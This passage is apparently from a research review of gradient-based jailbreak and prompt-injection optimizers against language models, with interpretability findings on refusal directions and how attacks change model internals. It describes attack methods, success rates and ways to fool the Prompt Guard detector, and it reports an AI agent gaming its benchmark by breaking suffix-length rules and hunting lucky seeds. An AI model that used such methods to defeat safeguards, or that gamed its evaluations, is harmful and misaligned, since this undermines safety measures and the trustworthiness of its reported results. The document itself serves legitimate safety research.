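ARCA, a gradient-guided token search that preceded GCG, missed more than two thirds of the cases even with ten times as many tokens as necessary.

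The test is narrow, though. GPT-2 has no refusals to overcome, and the optimizers didn't include GCG, which Zou and colleagues published later the same year. The solutions are also rare by design, while a jailbreak probably has many more because any harmful answer counts. If one context in a million works in the test, 256,000 random guesses (GCG's usual budget) would solve about 23% of the cases, twice ARCA's score at the original length, although ARCA may have had a smaller budget.

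The random-token task in *Claudini* serves as a newer version of this test, although *Claudini* used it for another purpose. Solutions should exist, because the suffix has room for an instruction to repeat the target. Yet GCG's average loss was 4.43, which, if it is a loss per token, corresponds to a probability of only about 1% for each target token.

Carlini and colleagues also tested gradient attacks that change an image instead of tokens. Some models accept images, which an encoder converts into vectors in the same space as the token embeddings. One of these models, MiniGPT-4, uses an unmodified Vicuna as its language model. When the attacker could add 30 tokens after a user's message, ARCA made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase 8% of the time, and GBDA did so 1% of the time. Gradient descent on an image's pixels succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4 and the two other multimodal models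 tested.

The image and text attacks both tried to make the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase, so the objective can't explain why the image attack worked better. Their inputs differed, since pixels vary smoothly and tokens don't. But an image can produce vectors that match no text, so the image attack's success doesn't prove that a working text exists. The researchers only conjectured that better text attacks would break aligned models, and GCG soon confirmed this with a 99% success rate on Vicuna.

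### Random candidates instead of gradient-chosen ones

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist 5,120 of about 2 million possible swaps. Pandya and colleagues tested how much this helps by running GCG twice from each starting suffix, once with the gradient's shortlist and once with a random shortlist of the same size. At each of 500 steps, both versions measured the true loss of 512 candidates and kept the best one.

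They used 50 prompt-injection tasks from the evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign, in which the attacker wants the model to print one word. For each task they computed

$$D_r=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{a=1}^{r}\Big(\min_k L_a^{\text{gradient}}(k)-\min_k L_a^{\text{random}}(k)\Big)$$

where $L_a(k)$ is the loss at step $k$ of the run from start $a$, and $r$ is the number of starts. A negative $D_r$ means that the gradient helped. With one start per task, $D_r$ averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so the random version did slightly better and the results varied enormously. With more starts, up to five, the average was −0.2 and the standard deviation fell to 2.5. Large differences on single tasks were mostly luck.

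An average near zero over 50 tasks doesn't quite show that the gradient is useless. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error is about 0.35, so the true average could plausibly lie between −0.9 and 0.5. At −0.9, the gradient would make the target word about two and a half times as likely.

GCG also makes little use of the gradient's ranking, because at each position it is as likely to draw the 256th-ranked token as the first.

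The result holds only partly in other settings. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) found a similar result for jailbreaks. Its method, RAILS, makes random one-token swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which requires the model's output scores but no gradients. The basic version, with a 20-token suffix and 250,000 evaluations, succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests to Llama 2, compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG with the same budget.

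The best evidence that gradients do help is Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimizer ranking, in which PAL finished significantly ahead of RAL, its counterpart without gradients, across four recent models with no added defense. The gradient wasn't quite the only difference, because RAL tested 32 candidates per step and PAL tested 128. RAL tied with plain GCG, probably because RAL's smaller batches allow many more steps for the same amount of computation.

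*Claudini* suggests that the gradient contains more information than GCG extracts. The AI agent in that study modified three optimizers in the same way, rescaling the gradient as it passes back through the model's layers. On random targets for Qwen 2.5, the lowest loss was 0.54 for the continuous relaxation ADC, 4.15 for a version of GCG and 8.66 for PGD, another relaxation. ADC received more tuning than the others, but its first version already scored below 1.41. All three had access to the same model's gradients, so the loss evidently depends heavily on how an optimizer uses them.

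### Why a fixed opening is a poor target

Even a perfect optimizer can fail if its objective is wrong. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes a GCG suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a probability of more than 60% of beginning its response with the target sentence. The attack had nearly succeeded by the standard loss, but the model completed the answer harmlessly.

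The standard loss can also be too strict. A model might comply in its own words without using the target sentence, and the loss doesn't count that as success. Developers can also train a model to avoid the target sentence, as they did with R2D2, which blocks the attack without removing the model's other harmful answers.

Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with the model's own answers. Their attack looks for a prompt $x$ that maximizes

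$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y)\big]$$

where $y$ is an answer from the model and $r(y)$ is a judge's harm score between 0 and 1. If the judge is accurate, this is the probability of a harmful answer, which is what the attacker wants. Nobody can average over all possible answers, so the attack uses a few at a time. With $K$ answers, each gets a weight

$$w_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

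and the attack minimizes $-\sum_i w_i\log p(y_i\mid x)$. If three answers score 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The search then makes the harmful answer more likely and the other two less likely. (A small correction handles cases in which all the answers score the same.)

At the start of an attack, a well-trained model hardly ever gives a harmful answer, so random sampling alone would provide nothing to reward. The attack therefore uses up to four answers: one built on the standard opening, one random sample, the model's most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer produced so far.

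They added this objective to both GCG and PGD and left the other settings of each attack almost unchanged. The table gives success rates in percent on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, reward | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
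| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The new objective helped in all ten comparisons. Some of GCG's gain may come from overfitting to the judge, which both steered and scored the attack. The PGD runs used a different judge for steering and still gained 26 to 30 points on the Gemma models, so overfitting can't explain all of the improvement. But PGD gained only 5 points on Llama 2. Sampling and judging answers makes each step slower, but on Llama 3 the reward-based attacks still outperformed standard GCG at most running times, even when GCG had 5,000 steps.

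The relative gain was largest on the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3, where GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% when the researchers replaced the standard opening with harmful answers from successful attacks on the undefended model, although this figure covers only the requests for which they had such an answer. With a fixed opening chosen to suit the model, the rate was 14%.

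In Li and colleagues' study, professional red-teamers succeeded on 52% of requests to the same kind of model, where ordinary GCG succeeded on 3%. The requests and judges differ, so the red-teamers' 52% and the 50% reached with the better objective aren't directly comparable. The defended model's answers to the optimized prompts also often broke down into stuttering. Even so, the better objective clearly closes much of the apparent gap between human and gradient-based attacks.

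The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered on Llama 3. Adding a random answer and lengthening the standard opening left the success rate at 34% to 36%, about where GCG started. Adding the remembered harmful answer raised it to 56%, and adding the model's most likely answer raised it to 73%. The attack improves once it can target a harmful answer the model itself produced. In one run, a random answer turned harmful at step 7 and the model's most likely answer at step 17. After that, the loss on the standard opening rose while the answers grew more harmful.

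The researchers also varied GCG's shortlisting and final selection separately. Random shortlists always did worst, which again suggests that gradients provide some information. But random shortlists with reward-based selection beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. A gradient computed for the old fixed opening also worked well as long as the final selection was based on the reward. On this model, selecting by reward improved the attack more than shortlisting by gradient did.

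RAILS shows the same thing more simply. Its basic version submits the string with the lowest loss. The full version records every string it tries and picks 100 candidates, half for their low loss and half from scattered points in the search. It then runs these on the model and uses a judge to find the ones that work. This selection and a slightly stricter loss raised success on Llama 2 from 42% to 78% with a single submission, and to 80% with several. The stricter loss accounted for only about 3 points. Many low-loss strings evidently fail while others from the same search succeed, and GCG normally submits just one string without testing it first.

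Nurlanov and colleagues didn't give GCG the selection step that RAILS uses, so their main result for Llama 2, 90% for RAILS against 44% for GCG, is weak evidence of which method searches better. They also took the GCG figure from earlier work.

Xu and colleagues showed with a two-stage loss that an objective can be improved without a judge. More natural targets also help. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized one suffix for ten requests at once, using openings from an uncensored copy of the model as targets raised the median harm score to about 2.9 times the baseline.

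### Aiming at attention

Pandya and colleagues proposed a different objective for prompt injection. Their attack, ASTRA, tries to make the model ignore everything in the prompt except the attacker's instruction. That instruction is to print a word, which is harmless, so the model would follow it if the prompt contained nothing else.

A language model has many attention heads, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it has read. Let $A_h[j]$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when the model is about to write, and let $J$ be the positions of the attacker's instruction. ASTRA minimizes

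$$\sum_h w_h\Big(1-\sum_{j\in J}A_h[j]\Big)$$

which is zero when every head that counts looks only at the instruction. The importance $w_h$ reflects how strongly the probability of the target word responds to small changes in that head's attention. ASTRA drops the least sensitive three quarters of the heads. It spends its first 350 steps on this loss and the last 150 on the usual one, with GCG's search procedure throughout.

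The table gives success rates in percent against two models defended with SecAlign. The first column shows how many tokens the attacker could adjust before and after the written instruction.

| Token budget | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0 + 20) | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 25 (5 + 20) | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 (10 + 20) | 35 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
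| 35 (15 + 20) | 45 | 72.5 | 70 | 82.5 |

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points, so the gap between 12.5% and 20% is only three tasks. Most of the other gaps are larger, and ASTRA leads in every row, but ASTRA takes about twice as long as GCG for the same number of evaluations.

The first five extra tokens helped GCG more than the next five. They were also the first tokens placed before the instruction, so their position may matter as much as their number. Testing a defense only against 20-token suffixes could miss this weakness.

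ASTRA also broke 10 of the 12 tasks where GCG had failed against StruQ on Mistral, and 8 of the 17 on Llama 3. Some of these successes may be due to the second attempt at each task.

The idea may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the model refuses because of the request itself, so drawing more attention to the request might not help. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried a related objective that draws attention to the optimized suffix. It did slightly worse than the baseline when they optimized for one request, but reached about 1.5 times the baseline's median score when they optimized for ten.

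### What a person already knows

A person who writes a jailbreak starts from things that models learned in training, such as following instructions, playing roles and continuing a pattern. GCG starts from filler and changes one token at a time, so it would have to pass through many strings that aren't sentences before it reached a useful one. Half an instruction may not lower the loss, in which case the loss doesn't guide the search toward the other half.

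The clearest measurement of how much this knowledge helps comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif's study, where a long handwritten template scored 72% on Gemma 3 12B with only filler in place of a suffix. When the researchers optimized suffixes for ten requests at once inside the template, they gained little, and two of the combinations they tried scored lower than the template with filler. However, this is one template on one model, and the same template achieved nothing by itself on Llama 2 or Llama 3.

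Some optimizers draw candidates from a language model's predictions, which gives them limited prior knowledge of what ordinary text looks like. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, two of these methods, BEAST and AdvDecoding, reached a low loss quickly and ranked higher with small computing budgets than with large ones. Then they stopped improving, partly because both finish after choosing 20 tokens. Prior knowledge of ordinary text gives a search a good start, but it doesn't identify which text will make an attack succeed.

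A shortcut that works on one task doesn't necessarily help with another. In *Claudini*, the GPT-5.5 agent's method, which starts from the target itself, nearly solved the random-token task. On prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, the same method did worse than the best tuned version of an older optimizer.

RAILS is the main evidence that a search can succeed without human knowledge. It uses no template and no attacker model, but it reports success rates of 90% on Llama 2, 93% on Llama 3, and 100% on Vicuna, Qwen and Baichuan 2. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, and the attack was allowed up to 20 submissions per request. Even so, human knowledge seems to save search effort, and an attacker with access to output scores can replace that knowledge with more search and better selection.

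### Transfer and unnatural text

GCG has trouble producing suffixes that transfer to closed models. Its gradient scores the tokens of one vocabulary, so attacking several models at once is awkward unless they share a tokenizer. RAILS avoids this by treating the suffix as text. Each model tokenizes the text with its own tokenizer and computes a loss, and RAILS adds up the losses, giving more weight to models on which the attack still fails.

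The table shows transfer success rates in percent on closed models from 2023 and 2024. TAP has no transfer score for GPT-4 Turbo because its prompts came from attacks on that model.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS | 82.9 | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| GCG | 53.5 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| TAP | 60.0 | – | 40.0 |

RAILS submitted up to 20 prompts per request, which probably explains some of its lead. Nurlanov and colleagues credit the mixture of tokenizers, because adding Llama 3 to the source models raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. If there were 41 requests, that increase amounts to four more successful requests.

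They also found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model they were optimized on, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Zou and colleagues similarly saw transfer decline late in a run even though the loss kept falling. A longer or more thorough search apparently exploits quirks of the source model that other models don't share. Human-written attacks mostly rely on abilities that every chat model needs, such as following instructions, which may be why one template from Gray Swan's contest worked on nine models.

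Filters against unnatural text are a weaker explanation for the gap. HarmBench's comparisons on open models used no such filter, so GCG can't have been penalized there for producing gibberish. When Boreiko and colleagues limited how unnatural the text could be, a version of GCG adapted to the limit lost only 4 points.

Attackers can also target a filter if it is a neural network. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GCG to find one string that makes Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a widely used detector, label prompt injections as harmless. They optimized the string on 50 injections, and it worked on the vast majority of 1,953 others. They didn't check whether the injections still worked on a model behind the detector, and a separate test for gibberish would probably catch the string. An attacker would need one prompt that fools the detector, passes the gibberish test and still works on the model, which is much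 harder to find than a prompt that does only one of these.

### Optimizers designed by AI agents

If weak search is part of the problem, better search algorithms should narrow the gap, and AI agents can now write them. *Claudini* first shows how much existing optimizers gain from better settings. It used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 configurations of each of 25 published optimizers. Tuning alone cut the strongest method's loss from 4.02 to 2.45 on new random targets for Qwen 2.5. Comparisons that run GCG and its relatives with default settings therefore underestimate them.

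Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26 on the same targets by rewriting the algorithm, and beat the best tuned method within six attempts. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, reached 0.24 and independently arrived at the same basic idea. But an agent running on GLM 5.1 scored 3.64, worse than tuning alone. Against the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, Kimi's optimizer made the model print the attacker's word in 92% of cases, and Claude's did so in 84%.

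The agents' attacks on OpenAI's safety filter also show how easily an optimizer can become too specialized to one request. The researchers developed all the methods on one harmful request and tested them on 40 others. I-GCG, the best published method, had a loss of 0.02 on the first request and 0.91 on the others. Claude's best optimizer did worse on the first, at 0.13, but much better on the others, at 0.23. Two independent runs produced quite different algorithms but similar success rates, 75% and 80%.

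After about 95 attempts in the first of those runs, the agent began to game the test. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started new runs from its earlier best suffixes. The reported loss fell sharply, but the changes didn't help on new requests.

Combining existing methods by hand has brought smaller gains on actual jailbreak targets. Ben-Tov and Sharif merged PAL and MAC, the two best optimizers in their comparison, into one called McPAL. McPAL ranked first, with an average rank of 3.26 against 3.49 for PAL, but the difference was not significant.

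*Claudini* doesn't compare its optimizers with human-written prompts, so it can't show directly how far they narrow the gap. Little gap remains when the goal is to make an open model output a fixed string, because the best optimizers succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. That result doesn't show the same for jailbreaks, because every optimizer in the study still minimizes the loss on a fixed string. Geisler and colleagues got their large gains by changing that objective while keeping the old search, and neither study tried the new search algorithms with the new objective.

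## What different attacks change inside the model

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early explanation of why jailbreaks work. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These are competing objectives, and an attacker can set them against each other. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because training penalizes it for refusing harmless ones, and text that opens with agreement seldom turns into a refusal. In refusal suppression, the attacker instead tells the model to avoid the wording it normally uses to refuse.

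Mismatched generalization means a model learns its abilities from a wide range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower one. It may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicts that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combined prompt is further from the training examples. If so, people have an advantage, because the prompts they wrote in the chat logs examined by *WILDTEAMING* combined more tactics than those generated by PAIR, TAP or PAP.

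Both explanations fit gradient attacks too. GCG usually searches for a suffix that has the same effect as prefix injection, and the suffixes it finds look unlike anything in the safety training data. Almost any jailbreak either gives the model a competing instruction or looks unusual, so success rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers have therefore looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt.

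### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds one vector of activations for each token, which the next layer reads and adds to. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through open chat models and compared the average activations. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, restate the resulting definition of the refusal direction at layer $l$ as

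$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)}=\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}-\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean activation vector for one kind of request, measured at a fixed token position near the end of the prompt. Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be this direction scaled to length 1. To remove it from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, one computes

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

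For example, if $\hat{\mathbf{r}}=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$, then $\mathbf{x}'=(0,4)$. The part along the refusal direction is gone and the rest is unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues effectively stopped the models from refusing by removing the refusal direction from their activations at every layer. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. These interventions are causal evidence that the direction affects refusal. On HarmBench, removing the direction worked as well as GCG or better, without optimization for individual prompts.

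In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similarly simple structure with a different method. They trained a linear classifier to tell malicious requests from safe ones using the model's activations. On Vicuna and Llama 2, its accuracy passed 95% at the 10th or 11th layer and 98% in the last layers. Accuracy was much lower on Alpaca, a model without safety training.

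Moving the activations for malicious requests across the classifier's boundary by the shortest path led the smaller Llama 2 to give answers that GPT-4 rated useful for 92% of the requests in one set of 50 and 96% in another. Five malicious and five safe requests were enough to find a direction that removed refusal phrases nearly every time.

Experiments that edit a model's activations show that a small internal change can switch refusal off. But an attacker needs the model's weights to make such an edit, and the experiments don't show that a prompt can cause the same change.

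### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal involves more than one direction. They used gradient descent, rather than comparing averages, to look for directions that met two conditions. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

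The optimized directions had fewer side effects. Removing the average-based direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimized one lowered it only to 51.4. The average-based direction evidently includes some things besides refusal.

The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_N$, they defined a refusal cone as every nonzero combination

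$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1+\dots+\lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

in which each direction controls refusal. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Among the Qwen models, larger ones supported more dimensions.

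Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other just as strong as before at every layer. Several directions nearly passed, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the average-based direction.

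To test whether text could affect an independent direction, the researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded the suffix for suppressing it. The resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. A prompt can therefore suppress at least one extra direction, but ordinary jailbreaks may never do so. The researchers also trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which they had generated with the original refusal direction, and this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

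Five dimensions is still few in models whose activation vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120. Refusal involves more than one dimension, but it seems to depend on a small part of the model's activity.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the full prompt, which also includes the markers that close the user's turn. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether it was harmful, even when the model answered it, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

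Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions by asking models whether a request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction changed the reply for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness would have pushed the reply toward "Certainly", so the refusal direction seems to produce refusal wording without making the request look more harmful to the model.

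### Different traces from different text attacks

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked which of the two signals each of three attacks lowered in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The attacks were a persona template from the "Do Anything Now" collection, PAIR, and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. The table describes the signals in successful attacks on the Llama model, before it wrote anything.

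| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Persona template | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |

The persona result fits competing objectives, because the model still registers the request as harmful but doesn't refuse. CodeAttack fits mismatched generalization, because the model treats the disguised request much like a harmless one. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model should have refused these prompts if the refusal direction alone decided the outcome. Either the signal was too weak or other directions also matter, which would be consistent with the refusal cones.

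The harmfulness signal partly recovered once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues compared the attacks at the answer token where each one's signal peaked. There, the activations under the persona template and PAIR resembled those during other harmful answers, while CodeAttack produced a weaker signal. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes what it is writing but doesn't stop. However, they defined the signal as the difference between harmful and harmless answers, so it may reflect the text's subject rather than recognition that the model should have refused.

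The experiment compares text attacks only with each other. It leaves out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already studied it. Even so, an LLM-driven attack and a hand-crafted template left nearly opposite traces inside the model, which shows that attacks written in ordinary text don't all work through the same mechanism.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for features that many jailbreaks share. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the prompts on five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at the last token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. Probes trained on all the methods were right at least 70% of the time on new prompts, and over 80% on three of the models.

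The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack. When the researchers left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training.

The attacks may still have something in common even though the probes transfer poorly. A new template changes many things about a prompt at once, which could push all its activations to one side of the probe's threshold even if successful and failed attempts still differed in the same way as before. For some models, the probes also had few successes to learn from. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded in about 42 of 300 attempts (14%). Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

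Using the probes to edit activations provided some causal evidence. Edits guided by nonlinear probes changed the models' compliance more reliably than edits guided by linear ones, so a single direction probably misses part of what makes a jailbreak succeed.

### How optimized suffixes capture attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied GCG in more detail. They optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on at least 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

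The suffix acted through a few template tokens between the user's text and the model's answer. When the researchers stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly every previously successful attack failed. Blocking other paths from the suffix had much less effect. When the researchers supplied the model's compliant opening themselves, blocking the same path still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the loss of that opening doesn't fully explain the result.

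The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts, each with one failed and one successful attack making the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The attention outputs at those few positions are therefore nearly always necessary for the attack to succeed, and usually sufficient.

To compare suffixes, they measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from each part of the prompt. If $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ and $\mathbf{y}$ is the total, the dominance of a set of tokens $S$ is

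$$D_S=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{y}_i\right)\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high on dominance as the other kinds of suffix tested, which included a hand-crafted jailbreak that told the model to begin with agreement and cooperate. Because the dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1, the harmful instruction's share shrank.

This is one of the few direct internal comparisons of optimized and hand-crafted attacks, but it covers only one hand-crafted tactic, added to the end of a request, so it doesn't show how a long persona template or a conversation works. Hand-crafted jailbreaks also had fairly high dominance scores, and starting GCG from one usually produced suffixes that worked on more requests. Both kinds of attack may partly use the same mechanism, which GCG uses more strongly.

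Suffixes with higher dominance scores also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 at the best layer, which is moderate and doesn't establish a cause, but two experiments provide better evidence. Rewarding attention to the suffix during optimization raised the average share of requests a suffix worked on from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text cut the success rate on a set of difficult GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while general ability fell only slightly.

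The benefit to attackers may not extend to newer models, since a similar objective gave Ben-Tov and Sharif mixed results on Gemma 3 12B.

### Continuous prompts without readable meaning

Research on soft prompts suggests that the vectors in an embedding-space attack have little to do with text. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that researchers optimize and add to a model's input, usually to improve its performance on a task. An embedding-space attack does the same to obtain harmful answers.

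Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can do one task while its nearest tokens describe another. They trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on GPT-2 and added a penalty for moving away from a text chosen in advance. If $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task and $p_d$ is the chosen text, the training minimized

$$\ell(p)+\gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p,p_d)$$

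where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, they could match about 94% of a text's words and lose less than 2% of the accuracy. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts whose nearest tokens correctly described the task did no better.

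This is possible because each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, and a model can respond differently to each vector. In the earlier two-token example, the points 0.01 and 1 both round to the token at $+1$, but their losses are 0.0001 and 1. Khashabi and colleagues therefore warn that when a search finds a continuous prompt that works and has readable nearest tokens, those tokens may be unrelated to what the prompt does.

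Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, also found that soft prompts lie outside the regions of embedding space that natural language occupies. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a soft prompt trained to make answers concise. Its closest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so it wasn't near any of them. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, tried to train readable prompts for GPT-2 and found that more readable prompts performed worse.

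GPT-2 is small and old, but *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports the same disconnect in a model with 20 billion parameters. A soft prompt of 256 vectors made the model behave much more like a version trained for mathematics, mainly by getting it to check its intermediate results. Researchers could describe this effect by studying the model's answers, but not by inspecting the vectors or the words nearest to them.

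None of these experiments involved harmful requests, but they show why an attacker can't assume that a successful continuous prompt has a text prompt near it that also works. The continuous prompt may rely on how the model responds to vectors it never receives from ordinary input.

### Removing refusal without getting help

Cakar and colleagues combined GCG with the refusal direction. Their version of GCG ignores the opening of the answer and looks for a suffix that lowers the activations along the refusal direction. In its broadest form, it minimizes

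$$\frac{1}{L\,|P|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{p\in P}\left(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_p\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}\right)^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_p$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ and position $p$, $L$ is the number of layers and $P$ is the set of positions. Narrower versions use only one layer, one position or both. The one-layer versions use layer 14 of Llama 2 7B, where removing the direction reduced refusals the most.

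The researchers trained one suffix with each method for 200 steps and tested the suffixes on new harmful requests. They scored the answers with phrase matching (a search for refusal phrases), the safety classifier Llama Guard, and HarmBench's judge. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 39 | 0 | 0 |
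| Standard GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| All layers, one position | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One layer, all positions | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| One layer, one position, pushed below zero | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| One layer, one position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| All layers, all positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal direction removed directly | 98 | 54 | 62 |

Suppressing refusal at all layers and positions appears to work 91% of the time when measured by phrase matching, but only 1% when measured by HarmBench's judge. Phrase matching is a poor measure here because it counted 39% of the answers to plain requests as successes, though neither judge rated any of those answers harmful. An answer can lack refusal phrases because the model refused in other words, wrote nonsense or changed the subject.

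Removing the direction from the activations produced harmful answers to 62% of the requests, so the model was able to give them. The suffixes made refusal phrases less common but did not have the same effect. Even with the direction removed, phrase matching counted 36% of the requests as successes when HarmBench's judge did not.

Cakar and colleagues suggest that the broad objective scored higher because refusal is spread across layers and positions, though they also say that this objective may simply give the optimizer more information. By the HarmBench judge, targeting one layer and position did slightly better, but all the suffixes scored too close to zero to rank. The average over positions can also fall without changing how the model handles the request. Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request before it. It can lower the average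 only at its own tokens and the template tokens that follow, and one way to do so is to use tokens that carry little of the refusal direction themselves.

The test also gave GCG little chance to succeed. It ran for 200 steps instead of the usual 500 and had to find a single suffix for all the requests, so its score of zero doesn't contradict the 32.5% it scored on Llama 2 in HarmBench.

Xu, Huang and colleagues saw a similar gap with a soft prompt trained to attack the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On one set of 50 requests, 74% of the answers lacked refusal phrases, but only 28% were useful, and 68% had language problems such as repetition. Their own method, which edited the activations directly, produced useful answers to 98% of the same requests.

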